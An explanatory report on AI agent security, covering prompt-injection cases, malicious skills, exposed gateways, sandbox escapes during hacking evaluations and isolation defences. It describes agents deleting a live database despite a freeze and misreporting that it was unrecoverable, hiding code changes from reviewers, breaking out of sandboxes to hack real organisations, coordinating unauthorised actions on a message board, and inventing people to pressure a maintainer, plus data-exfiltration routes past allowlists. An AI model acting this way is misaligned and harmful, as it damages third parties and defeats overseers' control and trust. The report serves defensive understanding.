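Anthropic and Microsoft had rejected Forever's reports because users must first confirm that they trust a project folder. Gal Weizman of Forever replied that everyone confirms, because the assistant is unusable otherwise. The companies are right that opening a stranger's project carries some risk, but a user who trusts one folder has not agreed to share the whole disk. Anthropic did accept a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's.

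OpenAI took a similar position on an attack demonstrated in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. A malicious software library wrote an instruction file that made Codex slow down a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that this added little risk, since a malicious library can already run code. That is fair about the damage the library can do, but the instruction file also made Codex hide the change from the person who was supposed to review it.

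### Who reports the cases, and which cases they report

Forever, Salt Labs, PromptArmor, Zscaler and Check Point are all part of the security industry, and alarming findings help sell protection. That is a reason to separate what happened in a test from the possible consequences described in the headline. The findings can still be true, and in several cases the developer's fix confirms that there was a problem.

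Some evidence comes from people who don't sell such a product. The *Exploit Brief* from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, describes how coding assistants that examine outside code can expose the computer they run on. For Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), a journalist tested OpenClaw on a small separate computer with a throwaway e-mail account and fake documents. The assistant's only job was to summarise unread e-mail every five minutes. When an e-mail from an unknown address asked for bank details, the assistant found a fake bank statement and sent it back. Further e-mails led it to delete the documents folder and to download and run a script.

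The journalist had chosen Qwen3, a small model that runs on a home computer. GPT-4o Mini, an older, inexpensive OpenAI model, would send the statement and run commands just as readily, while the newer GPT-5 Nano asked for confirmation first. The test illustrates what a low-cost set-up can do, but it is a poor guide to how the strongest current models behave.

Published cases also overrepresent successful attacks, because researchers rarely report that an assistant correctly ignored a malicious e-mail. But thefts that nobody notices go unreported. These biases have opposite effects, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

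According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, researchers sent more than 630 reports to Meta's reward programme for its Muse assistant, and Meta accepted 64. The others may not all describe failed attacks, since a company can reject a report for being a duplicate or out of scope. In one accepted report, a malicious web page imitated the messages of Muse's own browsing tool, and the assistant took actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its classifiers now recognise the original attack and 100 variations, but it has published no independent check.

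### Malicious skills and tool servers

An attacker can reach an assistant without an e-mail or web page if the owner installs a harmful add-on. On 1 February 2026, Levi found an early campaign in the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills, then named ClawdHub, where one attacker had published nine skills containing malware. The attack needed no software flaw, because assistants are supposed to follow the instructions in skills their owners install.

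Later studies looked at many more add-ons but counted different things. The company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports what the company found in those it flagged as suspicious. Check Point looked for any kind of security problem in tool servers.

| Finding reported by | Add-ons covered | What the researchers counted | Result |
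|---|---|---|---|
| Levi | OpenClaw skills | Skills with one attacker's malware | 9, with about 6,880 downloads |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Tool servers flagged by Ox | Planted instructions or manipulated tools | 22% |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Skills flagged by Ox | Planted instructions or manipulated tools | 26% |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Skills flagged by Ox | Instructions to send data out | 44% |
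| ETN | 10,000 tool servers checked by Check Point | Any security problem | 40% |

None of these figures measures the share of all add-ons that are malicious. Ox's percentages describe components that had already looked suspicious, so they show what harmful add-ons contain but not how common they are. Check Point's 40% can include servers that are carelessly coded but not malicious. Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because one person may download a skill several times and never use it.

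The number of skills counted as malicious depends on how researchers define the term. For example, ClawHub's scan page *Manus AI Agent* classifies a skill as "suspicious" because its script inserts outside text into commands without checking it. An attacker could exploit that weakness, but it doesn't show that the skill's maker meant harm. The same page gives the skill a "Pass". Researchers would count this skill as malicious if they included all suspicious skills, but not if they required evidence of intent.

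Malicious projects disguised as skills and tool servers also appear outside the marketplaces. PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* reports that the company Island found thousands of them on GitHub. One attacker can publish hundreds of near-identical copies, so there may be far fewer attackers than projects.

Ordinary virus scanners catch some harmful skills. In *Weaponizing autonomy*, ThreatDown, which sells such a scanner, shows it blocking a skill whose Python script it recognised as malware. But Ox found that none of the skills it flagged ran code during installation, whereas 16% of the flagged tool servers did. In many harmful skills, the dangerous part is a few sentences of plain language, so a scanner that looks for harmful code may miss it.

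Ox reports that 67% of the tool servers ran on the publisher's own machines, which also makes them hard to check because an outsider cannot confirm which code is running. Comparing versions to catch a trusted server turning malicious would miss most of them, because 82% were already malicious in the first version Ox saw.

### Installations open to the internet

OpenClaw receives its messages through a gateway, and the security company NSFOCUS warns that everything behind the gateway is only as safe as the gateway's login. If an owner makes the gateway reachable from the internet without a password, a stranger can give the assistant orders as if they were the owner, without having to trick it with an e-mail.

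Researchers can look for exposed installations with an internet scan, a program that contacts a large number of addresses, identifies gateways and tool servers by their replies, and records whether each one requires a login. A scan misses assistants behind a home router, where most household machines are, and it may count decoys or count the same machine twice if it has two addresses. An installation with a login page may still be unsafe, because the password may be weak or stolen.

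Even a perfect scan would count only the exposed machines, not show what share of all installations they make up. Nobody has a count of all installations, because owners can copy and run open-source assistants without registering them. Ten thousand open gateways would be a quarter of 40,000 installations, the number Zhang and colleagues assumed when projecting how an attack would spread, but less than 1% of several million.

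A decoy can show how much hostile interest an exposed machine attracts. In the summer of 2026, Symantec set up one that looked like an unprotected AI system. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. Some of the requests may have come from harmless scanners, and one attacker can use many addresses.

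One visitor to the decoy was an automated attacker, whose operators had named its unsupervised mode "Skynet". It looked for exposed AI models, used them to steal credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software, and searched for further victims. Its instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec learned this because the attacker sent its full instructions to the decoy, but could not say how many real systems the attacker had taken over.

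Large companies also expose machines by mistake. Meta's reward programme paid its largest sum for a single flaw, 300,000 dollars, for a fault in a login check, not in the model. eWEEK explains that the check trusted a label that only local requests were supposed to carry, but after Meta changed its network, outside requests could carry it too. A researcher used this to read conversations and access tokens on virtual machines where Meta's staff were testing Muse. Meta closed the service about four months before the public launch.

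Credentials also leak in more ordinary ways. ETN reports that Check Point examined about 46,500 published software packages and found that 428 contained a private Claude Code settings file that the developer had included by accident. About one in 13 of those files, or roughly 33, still held working credentials, which anyone who downloaded the package could have used.

### What people let assistants use

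The most detailed figures on what people connect come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. TechRadar quotes these shares from its 2026 report on consumers:

| What consumers have given assistants access to | Share |
|---|---|
| E-mail | 36% |
| Web browser | 33% |
| Messaging apps | 31% |
| Cloud storage | 29% |
| Calendar | 27% |
| Health apps | 23% |
| Financial accounts | 20% |

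The quotation refers only to "consumers", so the percentages could be of all adults, of people who use AI, or of people who already use an assistant that acts for them. If a quarter of adults used such assistants, for example, 36% of those users would be only 9% of all adults. For the previous edition, *2025: The State of Consumer AI* (Carolan, Martin and colleagues, 2025), Menlo and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 5,031 American adults in April 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the country. Those sample details cannot be assumed to apply to the new figures.

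The separate shares also don't show which connections people combine, which is what the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two are about. Since 36% have connected e-mail and 33% have connected browsers, the share who have connected both could be anything from zero to 33%. The figures cover only apps and accounts, so they don't show how many people have connected a second computer, a storage box or a door lock.

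According to Forever's customer data, about half of its customers run a coding assistant in the Downloads folder at least sometimes. Clubic reports that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. About a quarter of sessions open a browser. Customers of a security company are hardly typical, but if they work this way, less cautious users probably do too.

E-mail deserves the most attention. If the assistant can both read and send messages, e-mail alone supplies all three parts of the lethal trifecta. It also extends the assistant's reach to accounts the owner never connected, because many services send password resets and one-time codes by e-mail. More users than the 20% who have connected a financial account may therefore have put one within an assistant's reach. Meta built a filter to hide one-time codes from Muse, but eWEEK reports that a researcher got past it with specially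 formatted text. Meta has since fixed the weakness.

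## Cases in which the assistant overstepped without an attacker

When nobody has hijacked the assistant, harm sometimes begins with a simple mistake in ordinary work. In other cases, it begins when the assistant cannot do a job in the expected way and looks for another way to do it.

### Deletions and leaks in everyday work

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding assistant of Replit, a company that hosts programs online. The assistant could run commands on the live database as well as on test data. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the assistant deleted the live records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him he could not restore them, but he tried anyway and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases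 from live ones automatically.

The same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, to move some files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, but the assistant carried on as if it had worked. Windows then gave every file the same name, so each one overwrote the last, and Gupta could not find the lost files. The assistant had only the access needed for the job, but that was enough to destroy the files.

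The outcome differed mainly because Replit had kept an earlier state of the database. Lemkin would still have lost the data if he had believed the assistant's claim that they could not be recovered, so an owner should try to restore a backup before accepting that data are gone.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a leak reported by the security company NordLayer in which an engineer asked a coding assistant to check proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to get one access token from a settings file that also held production passwords and the login for a personnel system. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time.

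When the file was missing from one fresh copy of the project, the assistant instead collected all the settings stored in the computer's environment, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and advised replacing the exposed passwords. NordLayer sells protection against such leaks, but they could plausibly happen with any assistant whose model runs on outside servers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

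In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each running copy, or agent, worked in a sandbox on a task from the ExploitGym benchmark. It had to produce a hidden piece of text, the "flag", as proof of success. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against hacking that its public products use, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

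The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could install software through an internal package service that had one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach outside sites. They also used the service as a message board, although agents with separate tasks were supposed to work alone. OpenAI had confined the agents but had not adequately confined a program they could call, which Lampson's transitivity rule was meant to prevent.

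OpenAI knew about the package service but not about the flaws in it. It did have warnings that agents were misusing the service, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
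- On 4 July, the agents' activity made the package service crash. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator rights, closed the routes it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents found a new route to the internet.

The agents then looked for solutions to their tasks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They used login tokens that users had left exposed online, along with further software flaws, to run code on 41 of its production servers and copy four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently linked to hacking benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but it had still entered the company's servers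 without permission.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate. In the agents' stored files, investigators found credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day.

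OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They kept attacking because they had read that the benchmark's published version also checked how an agent found the flag. OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in could not improve their scores.

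Agents also approved actions by other agents without having the authority to do so. One agent had hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system because its task did not permit this. Another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

OpenAI has since removed the package service from the affected environment and put two independent layers of network control around high-risk work. It also uses software to scan the models' written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. OpenAI estimates that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

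In June, responders had the information and let the test continue, so a faster alert would not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July. Much of what is known about the earlier warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

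### An open connection at a testing firm

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The tests used an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm, and required Claude to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a flag.

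Anthropic had told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of the environment to reach the internet.

The consequences differed:

| Model | What it did | What happened when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name; obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real in all four runs and continued |
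| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package in a public software library; 15 real systems ran it within about an hour | Considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that automatically checks new packages for malware. Mythos 5's package stole credentials from the company, and the model used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model had not targeted this company and had no information that it existed.

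The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in July. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It plans to monitor tests more continuously and check its outside partners more rigorously.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because Anthropic had given the models false information about their surroundings. This reasonably explains how the incidents began, but it explains less well why Opus 4.7 persisted after it had recognised a real system, or why Mythos 5 went to such lengths to publish its package. Mythos 5 needed an e-mail address to register an account, and it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before finding an e-mail provider that did not require one.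 Anthropic says this fell short of the behaviour it wants.

In an August post on outside tests, OpenAI (2026) describes a similar case at Irregular. The name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and OpenAI's model had likewise been told, falsely, that it had no internet access. The model broke into the real site through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for operating it. Irregular told OpenAI about the break-in on 29 July, paused the tests and added safeguards. It had found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

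Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) includes Meta among the developers whose agents reached real organisations from a test environment. Cross names prompt injection as a main cause of the year's incidents, which conflicts with Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings that, in their own cases, the models were pursuing the tasks their testers had set.

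According to Security Arsenal's *AI Sandbox Escapes at Irregular* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, Irregular blamed human oversight rather than faulty containment technology and argued that realistic tests of hacking ability need internet access. That may justify a connection that the testers have chosen and are watching, but not one they believe is closed.

### Tests with the internet open on purpose

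In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the exercise, in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. Mythos 5 also sent people harmful files and planted instructions for other AI systems to find.

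Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose two actions came from a single run. These shares are a poor guide to how often either model would overstep elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent had left accounts and instructions on the public internet that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a login token that another developer's agent had left exposed.

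Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the exercise appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. That cannot be the whole cause, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the information they needed. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not explain how they could use the open internet.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI now requires a reason for allowing internet access in each test. It is also adding network limits and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

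The false statement that the internet was unavailable, which Anthropic cites in explaining its own incidents, cannot explain what Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, because AISI had provided access. But AISI is not certain when, or whether, the model understood that it was dealing with real people. Mythos 5 may have treated them as part of the exercise.

### Government systems and later findings

OpenAI's agents also reached an Australian government server. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that an agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, and that Australia had begun a forensic investigation. The report, from a small outlet, places the case among tests in which agents bypassed restrictions to retrieve data. Writing files is a particular concern because the server's owner must check whether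 any of them could later run or change something.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint cites the Australian case and alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had made only 27 public. The incidents varied in seriousness, and not all were successful break-ins. No court has tested the claims.

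The complaint also describes a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent allegedly left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. If this is correct, OpenAI had improved its detection much more than its ability to stop a run.

In October, Trajectory Labs ran a test that it says involved Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, AndreyEx's Russian summary of published reports, reports that the company asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. The company didn't tell them to hack anything, but it repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs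 the benchmark they had been asked about. They looked for administrators' credentials, and some posed as Epoch staff.

Epoch noticed the activity and set up a channel where agents could write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch received 487 messages and counted more than 200 attempts to open the benchmark's records. Trajectory Labs later moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised that it was a copy and reconnected to the real server. Epoch could not independently confirm which model was involved.

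### Open connections and overcome barriers

In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, a threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout distinguishes incidents where a model exploited a flaw to get around its isolation from those where a configuration error had left a route open. A measure that would have prevented one incident might therefore not have prevented another.

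| Case | What the operators relied on | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replit database | An instruction to change nothing | A login that could not alter live data |
| Claude and OpenAI models at Irregular | A connection they believed was closed | A check of the connection before the test |
| AISI exercise | Agents using the internet only for tools | Limits on addresses and actions |
| Hugging Face break-in | A package service that passed only software | A second barrier behind the service, and a decision to stop |

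The testers at Irregular could have found out that the connection was open by loading an outside website from inside the test environment. The same check would have falsely reassured OpenAI, because its network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package service.

The main difficulty in closing an open connection is finding it. A barrier that an agent can overcome needs a second one behind it without the same weakness, because no one can identify every flaw in advance. Removing services that the task doesn't need also helps.

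In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents overcame OpenAI's barrier, but they got into Hugging Face partly with tokens that its users had left in public. Before that, they had built their first message board without exploiting a flaw, using a shared login that OpenAI had given them.

### What hacking tests say about ordinary assistants

Most of these incidents happened under conditions very different from household use. The testers asked the models to break into computers, often removed safeguards, and in OpenAI's case ran many agents with far more time to reason than its public products allow. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research version that OpenAI never planned to release. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

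The removed safeguards appear to matter a great deal. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of a public product. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. Both companies are assessing their own products, and the risk left after a hundredfold reduction depends on the starting rate. A model that overstepped in half of all runs, for example, would still do so in one run in 200.

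Agents have also overstepped without being instructed to hack. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet during training in May. The task depended on online files the agent could not open, so it tried to break through the package service to reach them. Another agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time. The page had no setting for this, so the agent gave itself full rights over the computer and changed the time another way.

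Both were ordinary office jobs that the agents could not do as intended. In cases like the second, OpenAI's training had rewarded the result, which probably made the behaviour more likely. The engineer's assistant that could not find its settings file behaved similarly, and it was working in a real company. The October test is further evidence of this behaviour, although few owners would order an assistant never to give up, as the test did.

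TechRadar reports a second case from NordLayer, in which an employee helped an assistant get around a company's restriction. The company's tool connection prevented the assistant from opening internal documents. The employee asked whether a new access token would provide another way to open them, and the assistant confirmed that it worked, with neither needing any hacking skill.

An assistant in the example home office would rarely have to overcome a barrier, because the owner has already given it broad access. If the owner asked it to free up space and it found too little to delete on the desktop, it could delete the household's backups without breaking any rule the computer enforces. The elaborate break-ins are better evidence of what a persistent model can do than of what is most likely to go wrong at home, where a deletion like Gupta's takes far less skill.

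OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken or impossible task and stop. Owners can ask for the same behavior by telling the assistant that an unfinished job is acceptable. But Lemkin's freeze was also a clear instruction, and the assistant still deleted the database.

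## Isolating the assistant on its own computer

Only the model enforced Jason Lemkin's freeze on changes. With isolation, the operating system or hardware enforces such limits, so they apply whether a harmful request comes from a planted instruction, a bad add-on or the model's own mistake.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, advises developers to use fixed limits of this kind rather than rely on detection alone.

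### Five kinds of boundary

The table lists five boundaries an owner can put around an assistant, starting with the easiest for a program to escape. The "host" is the owner's real computer. The kernel, the core of the host's operating system, controls every program's access to files, memory and the network.

| Boundary | What enforces it | What the assistant still shares | Cost | What it does not stop |
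|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The kernel's file permissions | Kernel, programs, network, files open to all accounts | Almost no slowdown; awkward file sharing | Sending out anything the account can read |
| Operating-system sandbox | Extra kernel rules for one program and everything it starts | Kernel, permitted folders and addresses | Little slowdown; some programs need exceptions | Attacks on kernel flaws |
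| Container | The kernel, which gives the program its own view of files and processes | Kernel, any folders the owner connects | Short start-up; some setting up | Attacks on kernel flaws |
| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, the software that runs simulated computers | Hardware, hypervisor, connected folders, usually the network | Full start-up; memory and disk space | Damage to connected folders |
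| Separate computer | Separate hardware | Network, any accounts the owner signs in to | Price, upkeep, copying files | Logins to other machines and accounts |

A separate account keeps the assistant away from the owner's private documents and saved login keys, provided the owner does not copy them across. It does little to limit the assistant's network access. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends using a separate account, where possible, in addition to a sandbox rather than instead of one.

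An operating-system sandbox also covers programs that the assistant starts indirectly, because the kernel applies the sandbox's rules to those programs too. The assistant's own software can inspect a command before launching it but cannot monitor what the command does next. NVIDIA warns that attackers exploit this by using a permitted tool to call a forbidden one.

Containers and operating-system sandboxes depend on the same kernel, so a strict sandbox can be as strong as a container. But a container usually starts with none of the owner's files, and the owner adds the folders it needs, while many sandboxes let a program read most of the computer unless the owner forbids it. A container is also easy to delete after each job.

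Some containers use gVisor, a program that handles most kernel requests in place of the real kernel, which leaves less of the real kernel exposed. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to an ordinary container but considers a virtual machine stronger.

An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. NVIDIA says the slowdown from using a virtual machine is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the language model, but gives no measurements. Another drawback matters mainly to companies. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that customers' security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine of Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

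A separate computer protects the owner's main machine even if an attacker breaks the hypervisor. How much else it protects depends on what the owner stores on it and connects it to. The journalist who tested OpenClaw kept real accounts and documents off the spare machine, so little was at risk. If the owner of the example home office moves the assistant to a spare computer but saves the same passwords there and plugs it into the same switch, the assistant can still reach the storage box, the hub and the front door.

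The ranking is based on how hard each boundary is to escape, but an assistant can often do harm without escaping. A virtual machine with internet access and the whole documents folder shared protects those documents less than a simple sandbox with one folder and no network access.

Anthropic also considers who will use the assistant. Programmers can often judge whether a command is dangerous, so Claude Code runs on their own computer in a sandbox and can ask them to approve exceptions. Cowork's typical user can't be expected to read commands, so Anthropic gave Cowork a virtual machine whose limits do not depend on the user's judgement.

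### Limiting access to files

Whatever the boundary, the assistant needs a working folder, and the owner has to decide what it may read, change and delete there and elsewhere. NVIDIA proposes four levels of rule:

1. Some sensitive files stay off limits, and nobody can override this by approving a request.
2. The assistant can freely read and write in its working folder, except for configuration files.
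3. The owner permits a few named exceptions, such as reading one particular login key.
4. Everything else needs the user's approval each time.

NVIDIA requires blocking writes outside the working folder, because a computer runs some files automatically. Without this block, a sandboxed assistant could add a command to the file that the owner's command line loads at start-up. The next time the owner opened a command line, that command would run outside the sandbox with all the owner's rights.

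NVIDIA's guidance, which is for programmers, recommends but does not require limits on what an assistant can read. An owner who keeps bank statements and medical letters on the same computer has good reason to treat those limits as mandatory too.

Claude Cowork can connect a folder with read-only access, read and write access, or read and write access without deletion. The last option would help if an assistant tried to free up space by deleting old photographs. It may not help with a mistake like the one Anuraag Gupta reported, in which each file overwrote the one before, unless the software also keeps earlier versions.

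A link in the working folder can point to a file elsewhere on the disk. If the software checks only the link's own location, the assistant can read or change files outside the folder. The software therefore has to follow the link and then check whether the real location is permitted.

A sandbox needs to limit network access as well as file access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an assistant with open network access can send out any login key it can read, and an assistant that can write to any file can change system files to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

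### Why an allowed address can still carry data out

In a common arrangement, the sandbox has no direct internet connection. Every request goes to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards only requests to destinations on the outbound allowlist.

An outside researcher found a way past this arrangement in Cowork. Anthropic describes the attack in general terms:

1. The user's working folder contains a malicious file with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
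2. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions.
3. It collects other files from the folder and uploads them to Anthropic's file storage, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy sees that the request is going to Anthropic, an address Cowork needs in order to work, and lets it through.
5. The files arrive in the attacker's account.

The virtual machine and the allowlist both worked as designed. Anthropic concludes that allowing an address means allowing every function available there, including uploads. Superhuman and Codex had the same weakness.

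Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding another proxy inside the virtual machine. It passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the token that the virtual machine received for that session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Most owners can't inspect requests this way, but they can keep the allowlist short and consider whether a stranger could open an account, fill in a form or collect a file at each address.

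Data can also leave through the system that looks up internet addresses. A program can put a password into the name of a website and request a lookup, and whoever runs the server for that name receives the password. NVIDIA therefore recommends allowing lookups only through trusted servers. Some developers also stop their assistants from automatically opening web addresses that are not in a public index, according to the Frontier Model Forum. An address an attacker has just made to carry stolen data would not be in the index.

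### Keeping credentials away from the assistant

An assistant cannot reveal a password it has never had. A separate service, often called a credential broker, can hold the password and use it on the assistant's behalf. Anthropic does this for the web version of Claude Code when the assistant saves its work to GitHub:

1. The assistant sends the change to a proxy with a credential that works only there.
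2. The proxy checks that credential and confirms that the change is going to the permitted part of the project.
3. It adds the real GitHub token and forwards the change.

A hijacked assistant could still submit harmful code to the permitted part, but it could not steal the real token and use it later or on the owner's other projects.

Cowork leaves the user's passwords in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's login. NVIDIA advises starting each sandbox with no credentials and supplying only those the task requires, preferably for a short time. Some products have a "logged out" mode, in which a browsing assistant works without access to any of the user's accounts.

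These limits matter even when nobody has planted text in a web page or document. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a message that looked like a normal request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

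Defences against planted instructions look for text that conflicts with what the user wants, so they don't catch instructions that come from the user, as these did. A rule against reading the credentials file would have stopped the theft, and so would an outbound allowlist.

### Configuration files, snapshots and backups

An assistant that can edit its own configuration files can remove its own limits. These files may also contain commands that start tool servers or that the assistant's software runs automatically at certain moments (hooks). These commands often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends that the operating system block every change the assistant tries to make to such files, including those in the working folder, with no option to approve one. The owner can still edit the files by hand. This rule would have blocked the change that Codex made to its own settings in Forever's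 tests.

Protection has to begin before the assistant reads a project's configuration. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, a project from the internet contained a hook, and Claude Code loaded it during start-up. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading or running anything from the project.

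A snapshot saves the state of a virtual machine so that the owner can return to it if an attack succeeds. In their tests of OpenClaw and similar assistants, Pirch and colleagues returned each virtual machine to a clean snapshot before every run so that one attack couldn't affect the next. An owner can do the same between jobs to remove false memories, malicious skills and leftover passwords. NVIDIA suggests deleting and rebuilding long-running environments on a schedule, such as once a week.

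A snapshot of the virtual machine does not usually include a folder shared from the host, because that folder is on the host's disk. Restoring a snapshot also does not undo the assistant's actions outside the virtual machine, such as sending an e-mail or unlocking a door. Several snapshots are better than one, since the latest may already contain the problem.

For the connected folder, the owner needs a backup that the assistant cannot delete. In the example home office, the assistant can change the storage box that holds the backups. The storage box could instead copy the working folder on a schedule, using an account that exists only on the box, and keep older versions for a few weeks. The assistant could still ruin the current files, but not the earlier copies.

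Activity logs need the same protection. In Pirch and colleagues' tests, an attacker able to message the assistant could alter its logs in three of the four products. An owner investigating a lost file would then have no reliable record of what the assistant had done.

### Add-ons and tool servers outside the sandbox

Many products put only command-line programs in the sandbox. Hooks, scripts that come with skills, and local tool servers may run outside it with the owner's full rights. This arrangement breaks Lampson's transitivity rule.

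Anthropic at first ran Cowork's local tool servers inside the virtual machine, but later moved them to the host. Inside the virtual machine, the servers were hard to inspect and sometimes broke when it changed, and some needed to work with other programs on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user chooses to install.

This fairly describes who is responsible for them, but it can mislead an owner who thinks the virtual machine contains everything. A tool server on the host might be able to read a private document that the virtual machine cannot, and a hijacked assistant could get that document just by requesting it from the server.

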